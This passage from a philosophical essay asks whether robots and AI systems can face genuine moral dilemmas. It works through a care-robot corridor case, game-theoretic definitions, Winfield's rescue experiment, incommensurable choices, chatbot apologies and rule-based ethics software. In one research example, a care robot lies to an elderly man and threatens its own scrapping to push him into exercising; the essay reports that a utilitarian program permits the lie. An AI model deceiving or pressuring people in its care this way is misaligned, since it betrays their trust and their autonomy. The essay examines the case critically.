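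On this view, a dilemma is a relation between requirements and available acts. McConnell's definition fits the view because it does not mention guilt, deliberation or consciousness. Any system to which requirements apply can therefore be in a dilemma, whatever it feels. If the care robot is required to help each resident and can reach only one, it is in the same position as the nurse.

This removes one common reason for treating the robot differently. But the argument works only if the robot is under requirements, which can mean two very different things.

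### Norms in the program and duties of the robot

In the weak version of the view, a robot is in a dilemma when its own norms conflict. An engineer might have programmed the care robot to "help every resident who falls", and on the night in question it cannot help both residents. In the strong version, the conflict is between moral requirements that really bind the robot, so it fails to meet at least one of them whatever it does.

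Machines whose norms conflict already exist, at least in simulation. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, built five agents that each control a rescue vehicle. In their main illustration, a user orders the agent to rescue John. It could pick up Sheila on the way, but then it would miss John's deadline. Entering hazardous areas also breaks a norm. One agent gains 100 points for each person it delivers to safety and 50 for each person on board. It loses 100 for each death, and loses further points for time and hazards. Picking up Sheila raises its score, so it makes the detour, and John dies. Another agent, called "dutiful", first checks whether the detour would make John's rescue impossible. It leaves Sheila, saves John by a safe route, and then has time for a third victim, Max.

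Each agent's designers decided which of its norms gives way, so each agent has an answer. The agents face conflicts between norms, but not dilemmas in the strict sense, even by their own rules. The care robot is a better example of a dilemma if its only relevant rule is "help every resident who falls" and its engineer didn't specify what to do when two fall at once.

Even then, the weak version proves little. If a lift is programmed to answer every call within twenty seconds, and people call it from the second and nineteenth floors at once, it cannot reach both in time, but nobody would say that it faces a moral dilemma. It seems to matter that the robot's norms are about people's lives, but that isn't enough to give the robot a duty. A staff-room poster that reads "help everyone who falls" is also about people's lives, and it has no duty to help anyone.

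Defenders of the strong version can reply that a care home owes its residents help, although it has no feelings. But a care home has managers and staff who can understand what it owes and act on it, which is roughly why Courtenage thinks that companies can be responsible when machines cannot. Without such people, "ought" may only set a standard for judging how something performs, as when we say that a smoke alarm ought to sound when there is smoke. An alarm that stays silent fails that standard but wrongs no one, though its manufacturer may have wronged the people asleep upstairs.

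Machine ethicists, who study how machines could behave ethically, mostly assert only the weak version. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate statements from several of them. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson say that an ethical machine can make ethical decisions and act on them, but they would blame its designers and builders if it behaved badly. The roboticist Alan Winfield treats whether a computer can model moral behaviour as a scientific question. Alejandro Rosas comes closest to the strong version, but only for future systems. He expects an AI with human-level intelligence to have the status of a person and to need moral knowledge of its own.

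Other claims that machines face moral dilemmas are weaker than they sound. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) write that AI systems "increasingly face moral dilemmas", but they say they take a very broad view of what counts as one, which they contrast with Sinnott-Armstrong's earlier work. Their first example is a game in which one player trusts another with money, the money triples, and the second player decides how much to give back. Most people think the second player ought to return some of it, so the example seems to have an answer. Matthias Scheutz argues that any ordinary situation can become a moral dilemma for a robot, but he means that whatever the robot does might harm someone.

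### A definition from game theory

If a dilemma is a relation between requirements and acts, it should be possible to define it precisely without mentioning minds. Naumov and Yew (2021), in *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, come close to doing this. They say that an agent faces a dilemma between several statements if it has to choose which of them will be true. More exactly, a set of statements is a dilemma for an agent if it meets two conditions:

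- Whatever the agent does, its act guarantees the truth of some particular statement in the set.
- No smaller set, made by removing some of the statements but not all, meets the first condition.

We can test this on the corridor example. Let L be the statement that the resident on the left dies, and R the statement that the resident on the right dies.

| The robot's act | What the act guarantees |
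|---|---|
| **Go left** | R |
| **Go right** | L |
| **Stand still** | L and R |

Every act guarantees L or guarantees R, so the first condition holds. We cannot remove either L or R, because going right guarantees only L and going left guarantees only R. The robot therefore faces a dilemma between L and R, and standing still does not avoid it. The second condition excludes irrelevant statements. Without it, we could add "it is raining in Paris" to the set, and the weather would count as part of the robot's dilemma.

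Suppose the robot can also spin a random device and go wherever it points. This guarantees that one of the residents will die, but it guarantees neither L nor R. The first condition fails, so the robot no longer faces the dilemma. Naumov and Yew intend this result. In their example, an agent can kill Alice, kill Bob, or take a neutral action that leaves to chance which of them dies. They say the neutral action lets the agent avoid the hard choice.

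The same example shows why they could not define a dilemma in terms of blame. On a familiar account, an agent is to blame for something that happened if the agent could have prevented it. Suppose the robot can only go left or right. If the resident on the left dies, the robot is to blame for that death, since it could have gone left. But it is not to blame for the fact that *someone* died, since it could not have prevented that.

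Adding the random device doesn't change what the robot can be blamed for. It could make the robot blameworthy for something new only if spinning it prevented something that the other acts could not. But spinning it can lead to either death, so it prevents only what would happen in neither case, and going left already prevents that. No statement about blame, however complicated, can therefore distinguish the robot with the device from the robot without it. Yet by the definition, only the robot without it faces a dilemma, so blame cannot be what makes the difference.

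### Limits on sacrifice

Most agents refuse some acts, so Naumov and Yew give every act a cost and every agent a limit on the cost it will accept. Acts above the limit do not count as options. A cost might be the number of people an act is certain to kill beyond the unavoidable minimum. If four acts are certain to kill 5, 9, 5 and 7 people, their costs are 0, 4, 0 and 2, and an agent with a limit of zero may choose only the first or the third.

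In the main example, two cars are heading for four pedestrians stranded on a highway, and neither can stop in time. Each car can pull left, drive straight, or pull right and hit a bus. The table lists who dies, although only some of the passengers on the buses do.

| | Car b pulls left | Car b drives straight | Car b pulls right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Car a pulls left** | pedestrians | people in a and b | people in b and bus d |
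| **Car a drives straight** | people in a and b | pedestrians | people in b and bus d |
| **Car a pulls right** | people in a and bus c | people in a and bus c | people in a, b and both buses |

Car a's dilemma is between pulling right and doing anything else. Pulling right is certain to kill its own passengers and some of those in bus c. Doing anything else guarantees only that one of three things will happen: the pedestrians die, the cars collide, or car b hits bus d.

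Now suppose car a may never do anything certain to kill its own passengers. (A Mercedes-Benz manager once proposed something similar for self-driving cars, and the company later retracted it.) This rules out pulling right but still allows pulling left, which kills the passengers only if car b drives straight. Car a is left with the three-part "or" whatever it does, which is not a dilemma in the ordinary sense. Car b's dilemma also changes, because it no longer has to account for a crash between car a and bus c. So limiting what one agent will do can change another agent's dilemma.

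If both cars have this limit and decide together, they can still choose a head-on collision that kills everyone in both. Neither car's own act is certain to cause the collision, so the limit does not rule it out.

In *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games*, Cao and Naumov (2019) instead use costs to measure blame. They follow the philosopher Shelly Kagan's suggestion that the more someone would have had to sacrifice to prevent a harm, the less we should blame them for letting it happen. In Naumov and Yew's logic, the cost only determines which acts are available and has no effect on blame.

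### Forced choice or moral conflict

The definition captures forced choice well, but it may not capture moral conflict, for several reasons. First, the statements can be about anything. In Naumov and Yew's proof about blame, the agent faces a dilemma between an arbitrary statement and its negation. By the same definition, anyone with a hand on a light switch faces a dilemma between the light being on and the light being off.

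The options also do not have to be evenly balanced. A choice between killing one person and killing five meets both conditions, even if killing five is plainly worse. Naumov and Yew include such cases deliberately, since they say they are studying trolley problems in a broad sense. As a result, most of their dilemmas would be merely apparent in McConnell's terms.

The random device is a more serious problem. As with the nurse's coin toss, choosing at random does not cancel the claim of the resident left behind. The definition depends on whether an agent knowingly chooses who dies, but McConnell's depends on whether the agent can do everything it ought to do, and choosing at random does not make that possible.

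Naumov and Yew also say that an agent who can't tell which of two buttons kills Alice and which kills Bob faces no dilemma between the two deaths. But if a power cut leaves the nurse unable to tell which resident is at which end of the corridor, she still ought to help each of them and still can't help both. Her ignorance prevents her from choosing between the two people, but it doesn't change what she owes them.

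Naumov and Yew require at least one act to have a cost of zero, so that an agent always has something it may do. They also suggest representing an absolute prohibition as an infinite cost. Together, these rules cannot describe the most tragic cases, in which every option is absolutely forbidden, as Sophie's options seem to be.

Some of these difficulties come from game theory itself. Conitzer and colleagues describe a runaway train that will kill one person unless somebody diverts it onto another track, where it will kill one other person. Many people think diverting it would be wrong because it means killing someone instead of letting someone die. But the two options are symmetrical in the usual diagram of the game. The researchers propose labelling one act at each decision point as passive, and accept that other labels may be needed.

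We could try to repair the definition by listing the agent's moral requirements and saying that it faces a conflict when no available act meets them all. The random device would then make no difference, and choosing whether a light is on or off would not count as a conflict unless someone had promised both. We would still have to add that neither conflicting requirement overrides the other, and someone would have to supply the list. For the weak version, an engineer can do this by writing the robot's norms. For the strong version, we would need to know which requirements really bind the robot, which we cannot learn from a formal definition.

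### The robot that saved neither

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, tried something very like the corridor case with real robots. The robots were e-pucks, which are small and wheeled, and the arena measured 220 by 180 centimetres. A 60-centimetre square of the solid floor counted as a hole. One robot, A (after Isaac Asimov), got the hole's position from a tracking system. Another, H, stood in for a person. H had no information about the hole and drove straight towards it, but it turned aside for obstacles, so A could keep it out of the hole by moving into its path.

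A chose its moves with the help of what the researchers call a consequence engine, which is a simulation of the robots and the arena. Every half second, the engine tried out about 30 possible next moves, looked ten seconds ahead, and scored the danger to each robot. A simple rule then picked the move:

- If H is equally safe whatever A does, choose a move that is safe for A.
- Otherwise, choose the move that is least dangerous for H.

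To illustrate the rule, the researchers give falling into the hole a danger score of 10 and a slow collision a score of 4. If A stands still, its own score is 0 and H's is 10. If A blocks H, both score 4. Under the rule, A blocks H, even though the collision is worse for A than standing still.

On its own, A always avoided the hole. With H in the arena, A left its route to block H and then carried on to its destination, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then ran 33 trials with H2, a second stand-in for a person. H and H2 started at equal distances from the hole, both heading towards it.

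| Outcome | Runs | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| **A saved one robot** | 16 | 48% |
| **A saved both** | 3 | 9% |
| **A saved neither** | 14 | 42% |

These counts come from Winfield's (2014) blog post, also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, which explains the failures. A had time to save one robot, but it would start towards H, detect the danger to H2 and turn round, and by then it was too late to save either. The consequence engine started afresh every half second with no memory of its last result, so A could abandon a choice it had already made.

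Most of the successes were due to luck. The robots never started from exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected one danger before the other, and A reached the first robot before the second could distract it. In the three double rescues, A saved the first robot quickly enough to save the other too. The researchers could have added a rule for choosing between H and H2, but they chose not to because they thought such a rule needed an ethical justification rather than an engineering one.

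Winfield and colleagues conclude that even a minimally ethical robot can face a dilemma. This fits the weak version, since A's rule favoured rescuing each robot and A could rarely rescue both. The experiment is not evidence for or against the strong version, because H and H2 were e-pucks, the hole was imaginary, and nobody had a claim on A. Winfield does not suggest otherwise. When a blog reader commented that there was no mind to be made up, he agreed and said he had used too much "anthropomorphic licence". He also told the magazine Elektor that his robots, unlike adult humans, cannot choose whether to behave ethically.

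### Hesitation and its cure

Whatever we think about choosing between H and H2, saving one of them is better than saving neither. So in those 14 runs, when A hesitated and saved neither, it failed at something that has a right answer. Its hesitation therefore doesn't show that it faced a dilemma, even though people in dilemmas often hesitate too. An opponent of dilemmas could say that A had a disjunctive duty to save one or the other and failed to meet even that.

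Hesitation and conflict can also occur separately. A robot with the same memoryless controller might shuttle between two equally distant charging points until its battery ran out, with nothing moral at stake. An engineer could stop A's hesitation by adding a rule to finish any rescue it has begun, unless that rescue becomes hopeless. One robot would usually still fall into the hole, because a better controller would not give A any more time. Fixing the controller would therefore remove the hesitation but leave the conflict, such as it is.

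Researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's RAIR Lab, who build robots that reason in formal logic, call the failure unacceptable and blame it on A's "very minimalistic morality". They programmed a similar case in a simulated world, where a robot obliged to give health packs to injured soldiers finds two of them and has only one pack. The program represents the obligations in a logic that can express what agents know, believe and ought to do. It detects that the obligations conflict, then looks for a creative solution, such as dividing the pack in half. If half a pack does enough for each soldier, the robot divides it. Otherwise it chooses one soldier.

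This is better than freezing. If half a pack is enough for each soldier, the dilemma was only apparent, and the robot has found the right answer. If it is not enough, one soldier still goes without treatment. More sophisticated reasoning removes the paralysis in both cases, but it removes the conflict only if there was a way to treat both soldiers.

The researchers also say that preventing such failures requires, at a minimum, a carefully designed and highly expressive way of representing knowledge. This seems too strong, since choosing at random would also prevent them. One reader of Winfield's blog quoted a passage from Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn* in which a robot that finds two alternatives equally bad picks one at random and sticks to it, which takes almost no reasoning.

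Logic does make it easier to check what a robot will do. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Winfield report rebuilding A's consequence engine in a language designed for stating ethical rules. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that they replaced its numerical scores with reasoning about how severe each outcome was and who suffered it. They could then verify that the model keeps people out of harm's way when it can. But the 2015 paper acknowledges that someone outside the system must already have decided on the ethical priorities. If nobody has decided between two people in equal danger, proving that the robot follows its priorities does not settle which person it should save.

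More important here, a logical representation also lets a robot represent each obligation separately and retain a record of the one it did not meet. Once both robots were in the hole, A drove on to its destination, with no way of representing that it had left something undone.

### What a robot can do afterwards

Such a robot could do much of what we expect from the nurse the next morning. It could record that it did not reach the resident in room 12, explain why to her family, say it was sorry, and ask the home to compensate them. It could also report that the floor needs a second robot. Someone who cares mainly about what the family receives might think this is all the moral residue that matters.

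The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defines "machine guilt" by its function, as an internal state that prompts a robot to revise its representations after a mistake so that it does better next time. If human guilt matters because of what it leads people to do, a machine state with the same effects might matter for the same reason.

This account fits mistakes better than dilemmas. If the care robot went left and its "guilt" made it more likely to go right next time, nothing would have improved, because there was no error to correct and a future resident on the left would die instead. A more useful response would be to look for ways to avoid the situation, as Marcus recommended. But human residue is not only a way of learning. The nurse may know that she would do the same again and still feel that she owes the family a visit.

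Others hold that residue has to be felt. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita and imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors do everything they can, the father will probably live for another decade with a reduced quality of life. If they do not, his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that reproduces the advice of ethics experts, follows its suggestion and sleeps easily. Sparrow thinks this is a caricature of moral thought. Nobody would object if Adam had used an app to calculate his mortgage, because it does not matter who does the arithmetic. But a moral decision belongs to a particular person, and any remorse will be about what Adam himself did, whoever advised him.

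Sparrow argues that a decision could belong to a machine in this way only if we could make sense of the machine feeling remorse, and could imagine guilt blighting its life or forgiveness transforming it. He thinks we recognise such things in people's faces and bodies and in the lives they share with us, and that no amount of output from a machine could replace those. He concludes that the designers or users face the dilemma, not the machine.

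Sparrow has a good answer to the apparent counterexample of the unfeeling nurse, who feels no remorse but was still in a dilemma. She is the kind of being who could feel remorse, and we find her calm disturbing because something is missing. We would not think anything was missing from a vending machine that felt no remorse. Sparrow requires only that an agent could intelligibly feel remorse, whether or not it does in a given case. But this makes the capacity for remorse a condition for being a moral agent at all, so the disagreement is again about which systems moral requirements apply to. Someone who holds that conflicting requirements are enough for a dilemma can accept Sparrow's condition and conclude that robots do not meet it.

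Sparrow also uses "dilemma" in a different sense. He says that a situation is a dilemma because we do not know what to do, and that moral questions have right and wrong answers. This fits Adam, who may be looking for an answer he has not found, but not the nurse, who knows that nothing favours either resident.

Apology is a useful test because it involves both action and feeling. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, start from the philosopher Nick Smith's account of the weightiest kind of apology, whose twelve features include acknowledging the facts, accepting responsibility, committing to reform and redress, and feeling appropriate emotions such as sorrow and guilt. A bank's recorded apology for keeping callers waiting is at the other extreme. When a user told Microsoft's Copilot that its wrong answer had cost him $130, it replied that it understood how frustrating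 this could be. Magnus and colleagues think such replies are closer to the bank's message, because the chatbot feels no sympathy.

Magnus and colleagues also consider whether we could treat a chatbot's apology as a useful pretence. We can treat its factual statements this way. If a chatbot writes that a shop closes at six, we can pretend that it is telling us so and then check the shop. But someone who apologises is taking a stand on what she has done, rather than reporting a fact about the world. They say that if we only pretend a machine has done this, we learn nothing about anything beyond the machine.

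A care robot could do better than a chatbot on some of Smith's features. It could state exactly what happened, apologize to the right people, and help make amends. It would still feel no sorrow, and unless it was a moral agent, it would have no standing to accept blame. But even a sincere apology from the nurse could not meet Smith's whole standard. She cannot honestly promise never to leave a resident again, since she would have to leave one if two fell at once. Defenders and opponents of dilemmas also disagree about whether she did anything wrong to accept responsibility for.

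It is unclear whether people want a machine to admit moral fault. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of research on apologies by AI systems, describes a study that compared ways of restoring users' trust after a moral violation. An apology that admitted the moral fault did worst, and saying nothing did best. The review notes that users may have learned of the violation from the apology itself, so the study does not show how they would react to an apology for a violation they already knew about. Restoring trust is also a different aim from giving people what they are owed. The family in the care home might trust the robot less after hearing the truth and still be entitled to hear it.

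Apologetic words are also poor evidence that a machine will make amends. In a 2026 study of apology and compensation between agents built on language models, a Mistral model expressed regret and a wish to rebuild trust in identical words in two exchanges, but transferred nothing to the other agent in one exchange and 3 in the other. Compensation was often associated with later cooperation for GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but neither compensation nor cooperative language was reliably associated with it across all the models. The study's paper, *From Apology to Action*, recommends judging apologies by what the agents do next.

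By that standard, the care robot could do well. If the family receives an explanation and compensation, and the home buys a second robot, much has been repaired. But the money was the home's, and the robot gave up nothing. When a cash machine refunds a customer, the bank is repaying its debt, and we do not suppose that the machine owed anything. The robot's repairs could similarly be the home's way of meeting its own obligations.

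The nurse's guilt gave defenders of dilemmas some evidence that she had failed to meet a real claim. The robot's record is weaker evidence, because an engineer could program a robot to log an unmet requirement and apologise whether or not it owed anyone anything. A robot that kept no record might still have owed help to the resident in room 12, just as the nurse did on the night she felt nothing.

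## Whether a machine can tell an unresolved conflict from a tie

A care robot that tosses a coin to decide which of two residents to rescue may have scored the two rescues as equal, or it may have no way of comparing them. Nobody watching could tell which, but a small change to the case would make the two kinds of robot act differently. Only the robot that cannot compare the rescues has much in common with Sartre's student, who understood both of his options and still could not rank them.

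Two options are *incommensurable* if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current AI agents have two problems with such options. The agents fail to recognise that the options are incommensurable (the *identification problem*), and even an agent that did recognise this could only pick one arbitrarily, whereas people can often decide by deliberating (the *resolution problem*).

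### A slightly better rescue

Suppose neither resident will die this time, but the robot can still reach only one of them soon enough to do much good. Going left would spare one resident a lot of pain and preserve some of her mobility. Going right would preserve most of the other resident's mobility but spare him less pain. Scored out of ten for mobility and then for pain relief, the rescue on the left gets (4, 8) and the one on the right gets (8, 4). An agent that weights the two values equally gives both rescues an average of 6, so they tie.

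Philosophers use the *small-improvement test* to find out whether two options are equal, by making one of them slightly better. Suppose the rescue on the left improves from (4, 8) to (4.2, 8). If the original rescues were equally good, the improved one must also be better than the one on the right. So someone who prefers the improved rescue to the original one on the left, but not to the one on the right, must have found the original two incommensurable rather than equal. Sartre's student is probably like this. If he learned that he would be slightly more useful at the front than he had thought, he would be no closer to leaving his mother.

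Four agents were tested. The first gives the two values equal weight. The second does the same but ignores any difference smaller than 0.5. The third ranks one rescue above another only if it is at least as good on both values and better on one. The fourth, which Wang proposes, uses several weightings and prefers one rescue to another only when they all agree.

| Agent | (4, 8) against (8, 4) | (4.2, 8) against (4, 8) | (4.2, 8) against (8, 4) |
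|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal weights** | tie | prefers (4.2, 8) | prefers (4.2, 8), by 6.1 to 6 |
| **Equal weights, ignores small differences** | tie | tie | tie |
| **Must be at least as good on both values** | unranked | prefers (4.2, 8) | unranked |
| **Several weightings, must agree** | unranked | prefers (4.2, 8) | unranked |

### What each agent has represented

The agent with equal weights has an exchange rate of one point of mobility to one point of pain. With that rate it can rank any two rescues or call them equal, but it cannot represent the possibility that no rate is correct. Self-driving cars commonly choose their path this way. As Wang describes it, the planning program scores each path on safety, comfort, progress, energy efficiency and lane-keeping, then combines the scores using weights that engineers have tuned in test scenarios. No one claims that the weights express a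 considered view about who should bear which risks.

With real sensors, such an agent would hardly ever have an exact tie. It would score the two rescues at something like 6.0003 and 6.0001 and go left, just as it would if the scores were 9 and 2. If an engineer had added a rule to toss a coin in a tie, that rule might never run.

Telling the agent to ignore small differences would fix that, and it would then toss a coin even after the improvement. This makes it look like an agent with incommensurable options, but the middle column of the table shows the difference. Its scale is too coarse to register the improvement, so it doesn't prefer (4.2, 8) to (4, 8) either, although the improved rescue is better in one way and worse in none.

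The agent that compares the values separately represents both values and which direction is better on each, but not how much of one is worth a given amount of the other. Economists call an option *Pareto optimal* if no alternative is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Both rescues are Pareto optimal before and after the improvement. Wang denies that an agent can recognise incommensurability in this way, for two reasons.

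First, the method leaves far too many options unranked. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. The cake is better in one respect, so the method ranks neither option above the other, even though the choice is easy. Similarly, a rescue that scored (10, 7.9) would not rank above one that scored (4, 8).

Second, options can be Pareto optimal whether a person considers them equal or incommensurable. Wang compares a bundle of three apples and four oranges with a bundle of one apple and seven oranges. One shopper may be indifferent between the two, while another has no preference and would still have none if a grape were added to one of them. Both bundles are Pareto optimal for both shoppers. The example also shows that incommensurability is a relation between options, not between values. Apples and oranges differ in kind for everyone, but the indifferent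 shopper can still compare the bundles.

These are good objections to using the method to detect hard choices. But Wang also claims that agents designed as optimisers cannot find any options incommensurable, and this is too strong if "at least as good on both values" is the only ranking an agent has. Such an agent meets the formal definition and passes the small-improvement test, though it has the fault of finding almost everything incommensurable. Wang would probably reply that engineers use the method only to rule out bad options, and leave the final choice to something or someone else. In a study of liver transplants that Wang discusses, researchers simulated hundreds of policies for sharing out organs, identified those that no other policy beat on every measure, and left policymakers to choose among them. The chosen policy would rank all the patients by a single number.

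A trained agent might seem to have another way to register a hard choice. If it gives "left" and "right" almost equal probabilities, perhaps it is torn. Wang points out that the even split could equally come from missing information or from options that the agent treats as equally good. (Wang sets language models aside, even though they can explain at length why a choice is hard, because they seem to be predicting what a person would say and not weighing options of their own.)

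### Several weightings at once

Wang's remedy borrows an idea from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare a person facing such a choice to a jury whose members rank the options differently. Wang suggests building such a jury into an agent. Each juror uses its own weights, and the agent has a preference only if the jurors are unanimous.

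Suppose there are three jurors, who give mobility a weight of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and give pain the rest.

| Weight on mobility | Left (4, 8) | Improved left (4.2, 8) | Right (8, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.4** | 6.4 | 6.48 | 5.6 |
| **0.5** | 6 | 6.1 | 6 |
| **0.6** | 5.6 | 5.72 | 6.4 |

All three jurors prefer the improved rescue on the left to the original one. But they still disagree about whether to choose the left or the right, and would all favour the left only if its mobility score rose above about 5.3. Unlike the agent that compares values separately, this agent handles obvious cases easily, since every juror ranks (10, 7.9) far above (4, 8).

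Of the four agents, this one comes closest to telling a hard choice from a tie, but only because someone has decided which weightings to allow. If the outer jurors used weightings of 0.45 and 0.55, every juror would prefer a rescue that scored (5, 8) to the one on the right, while the original jury would still be split. The agent has no independent way to tell which jury is correct.

A split jury could also mean that the agent is ignorant. Engineers who believe that there is a correct weighting but don't know it sometimes test their designs against a range of weights, a method called robust optimisation. Wang insists that this is different, because the jury is meant for cases in which no single weighting is correct. But the numbers inside the two machines could be identical. What the disagreement stands for depends on what the designers had in mind, and they may be wrong. A machine could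 therefore distinguish a split from a tie and still be unable to distinguish a genuine dilemma from an apparent one. (A minority of philosophers think that every hard choice comes from ignorance. Wang disagrees with them but does not argue the point.)

Wang explores this remedy as a concept and leaves its technical feasibility to others. It would probably be slower and more expensive than a single set of weights, so it needs some advantage. Wang mainly argues that without it, we cannot fully align a machine with people who hold several values. If all ethicists agreed on which values matter and that no precise exchange rate between them was correct, an agent with one fixed rate would disagree with all of them about which choices are hard.

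Another argument is that a machine that learns from people's choices may learn preferences they never had. Someone who takes a holiday in Lisbon instead of Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it after some thought. A machine that records only where she went cannot distinguish these cases.

Wang also says that we would distrust someone who faced the student's choice and found it easy, and that we may distrust machines for the same reason. This argument is less convincing because, as Wang acknowledges, people have let ordinary software make decisions for decades without asking whether it finds any of them hard.

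### Settling the matter by deliberation

In Wang's sense, an agent resolves a hard choice if it starts with no preference and forms one by deliberating, without learning new facts. Someone who picks an option by tossing a coin hasn't resolved the choice, because she still has no preference. If Sartre's student thinks it over and decides to fight, his priorities have changed, and Wang describes him as having remade himself. No known technology lets a machine change its objectives this freely. Some programs do adjust their own reward functions, but they do so under learning rules that people designed for human purposes.

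A programmer could easily imitate resolution by having the agent pick an option at random after each split and dismiss the jurors who voted against it. An agent that had once chosen to spare someone pain would then lean that way in future, much like a person who has made up her mind. Wang would not count this as resolution, because the new preference has to come from real deliberation. That requirement is reasonable, but it means the machine's problem is a lack of deliberation. It matters less that people designed its learning rules, for the same reason that Hakli and Mäkelä's argument about fixed values was weak.

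The resolution problem also matters less in the care home than for Sartre's student. When both residents will die without help and there is no reason to favor either, the nurse can no more resolve the choice than the robot can. If she deliberated until she cared more about the resident on the left, we would think worse of her. This kind of deliberation suits choices about what sort of life to lead. A carer who owes two people the same thing is not making that kind of choice, and has to pick one of them.

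Wang isn't sure we should want machines that can deliberate, even where deliberation would help. A machine that could revise its objectives might revise them in ways we would regret, and its decisions would be even harder to interpret than those of current machines. Some choices between values should perhaps always stay with people.

### Picking one and sticking to it

The simplest way for a machine to choose between unranked options is to take the first in its list, but if the list has a fixed order, this is no fairer than favouring the lower room number. Wang thinks random choice is quick, takes little computation and is perhaps fairer, and that it is perfectly appropriate for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, though not for the student. Wang adds that randomising partly releases an agent from accountability, because its choice no longer depends on its internal state. That seems only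 half true, because a nurse who tosses a coin can still be asked why she tossed it, even though she cannot explain why it landed as it did.

A robot that picks at random between unranked options can end up with a worse option than it started with, a problem that does not arise with a tie. Suppose the robot sets off to the left, where the rescue scores (4.2, 8). A second later it reconsiders, finds left and right unranked, and turns round. After another second it does the same and turns back. Because the resident on the left has now waited longer, the rescue scores only (4, 8). The robot's own ranking permitted each turn, yet it ranks this rescue below the one it started with. The robot built by Winfield and colleagues dithered somewhat similarly, although it was following danger scores, not choosing at random.

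An agent with equal weights would not fall into this trap in quite the same way, because it would have a reason to keep going left as long as that rescue scored more than 6. An agent with unranked options could avoid it by following a rule never to take an option worse than one it has already turned down. A rule to finish any rescue it has begun, which stops the robot from hesitating, would also work here.

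### Asking a principle

A machine might instead apply a moral principle that does more than add up scores. Martin Mose Bentzen, of the Technical University of Denmark, applied one to Winfield's experiment in *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots* (2016). The principle of double effect comes from Catholic theology and sets out when an act with both good and bad effects is permissible. Bentzen formalizes the principle, and his main result is that whether it permits an act can be determined by checking whether a certain formula is true.

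Bentzen later helped to turn this into software. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, describe a program library that checks an act against several principles, and a prototype robot, IMMANUEL, that uses it to explain moral decisions to people. A programmer first draws up a model of the situation, which lists the possible acts, what causes what, what the agent intends, and how good or bad each effect is. The principle of double effect then permits an act if it meets five conditions:

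1. The act itself is good or neutral.
2. The agent does not intend any bad effect.
3. The agent intends some good effect.
4. No bad effect is a means to a good one.
5. The good effects outweigh the bad.

In one of their cases, a care robot has to get an elderly man, Mr Smith, to exercise. He is not interested, so the robot lies and tells him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails. He exercises, and his health improves. The researchers count the false belief as −1 and his health as +5, so a utilitarian program permits the lie. The fourth condition of double effect forbids it, because he would not have exercised without the false belief.

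By the same method, double effect permits the robot to go to either of the two residents who will both die without help. If the robot goes left, it intends to save one resident, which is good. It does not intend the other resident's death, and that death is not a means to the rescue. The software does not even count the death as an effect of going left, because that resident would also have died if the robot had stayed where it was. The same reasoning applies to going right.

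That may be enough to "solve" the dilemma if the question was what the robot may do. But it does not help the robot choose, because a principle that permits both options cannot break a tie between them. It also does not settle whether the resident left behind had a claim that the robot failed to meet, since the five conditions concern only whether an act is permissible.

Lindner and colleagues suggest that when principles disagree, a robot could signal uncertainty, hesitate and ask people what they think is right. They cite a psychological study that gives some evidence that disagreement is a good sign of difficulty. In the study, a utilitarian principle and a Pareto principle (which permits any Pareto optimal option) gave different verdicts in exactly the cases that people rated as morally difficult.

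In the corridor, however, this signal would come at the wrong time. When the two rescues are equally good, both principles permit going left or right and forbid standing still. Because the principles agree, the robot would not ask anyone. Now suppose that going left would also save the resident from a broken wrist. The utilitarian principle then permits only going left, but the Pareto principle still permits either direction. The principles now disagree, so the robot would stop to ask, even though the broken wrist has hardly made the choice more difficult.

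Choosing which moral principle a robot should follow requires a further principle. Bentzen (2016), in *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics*, recommends a Pareto principle for most civilian robots, including many rescue robots; double effect for disasters and war; and plain utilitarianism only in very remote cases. Bentzen admits it is difficult to say exactly where one context ends and another begins. Two people dying at opposite ends of a care home could count as ordinary care work gone badly or as a small disaster.

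The outcome also depends on the programmer's model. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) points out that a robot using this software cannot revise its model when circumstances change. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis (2024) describes a later version of the software, in which a smart home that controls the lights applies double effect when a fire breaks out after dark. As the example's title, "The Smart Home that would not Evacuate", suggests, the system does not evacuate the house.

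### Learning which reason wins

If nobody can write down the right priorities in advance, a machine might learn them from correction. Dargasz (2025) built a prototype based on this idea and tested it in simulation for *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis at Saarland University.

The simulated robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. If it bumps into people, they may fall into the river, and anyone in the river will soon drown unless the robot rescues them. At first, the robot can only deliver packages. When it ignores a drowning person, a "moral judge" tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and it adds a rule: if someone is in the water, rescue them. It can learn in the same way not to push people off the bridge. These are *default* rules, which hold unless a rule with higher priority defeats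 them. If the robot cannot follow both rules, the judge's feedback can teach it which takes priority.

Separate parts of the program carry out the rules. A filter can block moves that would push someone. Rescuing people takes skill, which the robot learns by trial and error. In the tests, the robot learned its reasons from feedback and acted on them, though Dargasz also reports limitations. The judge in these tests was a simple program standing in for human stakeholders.

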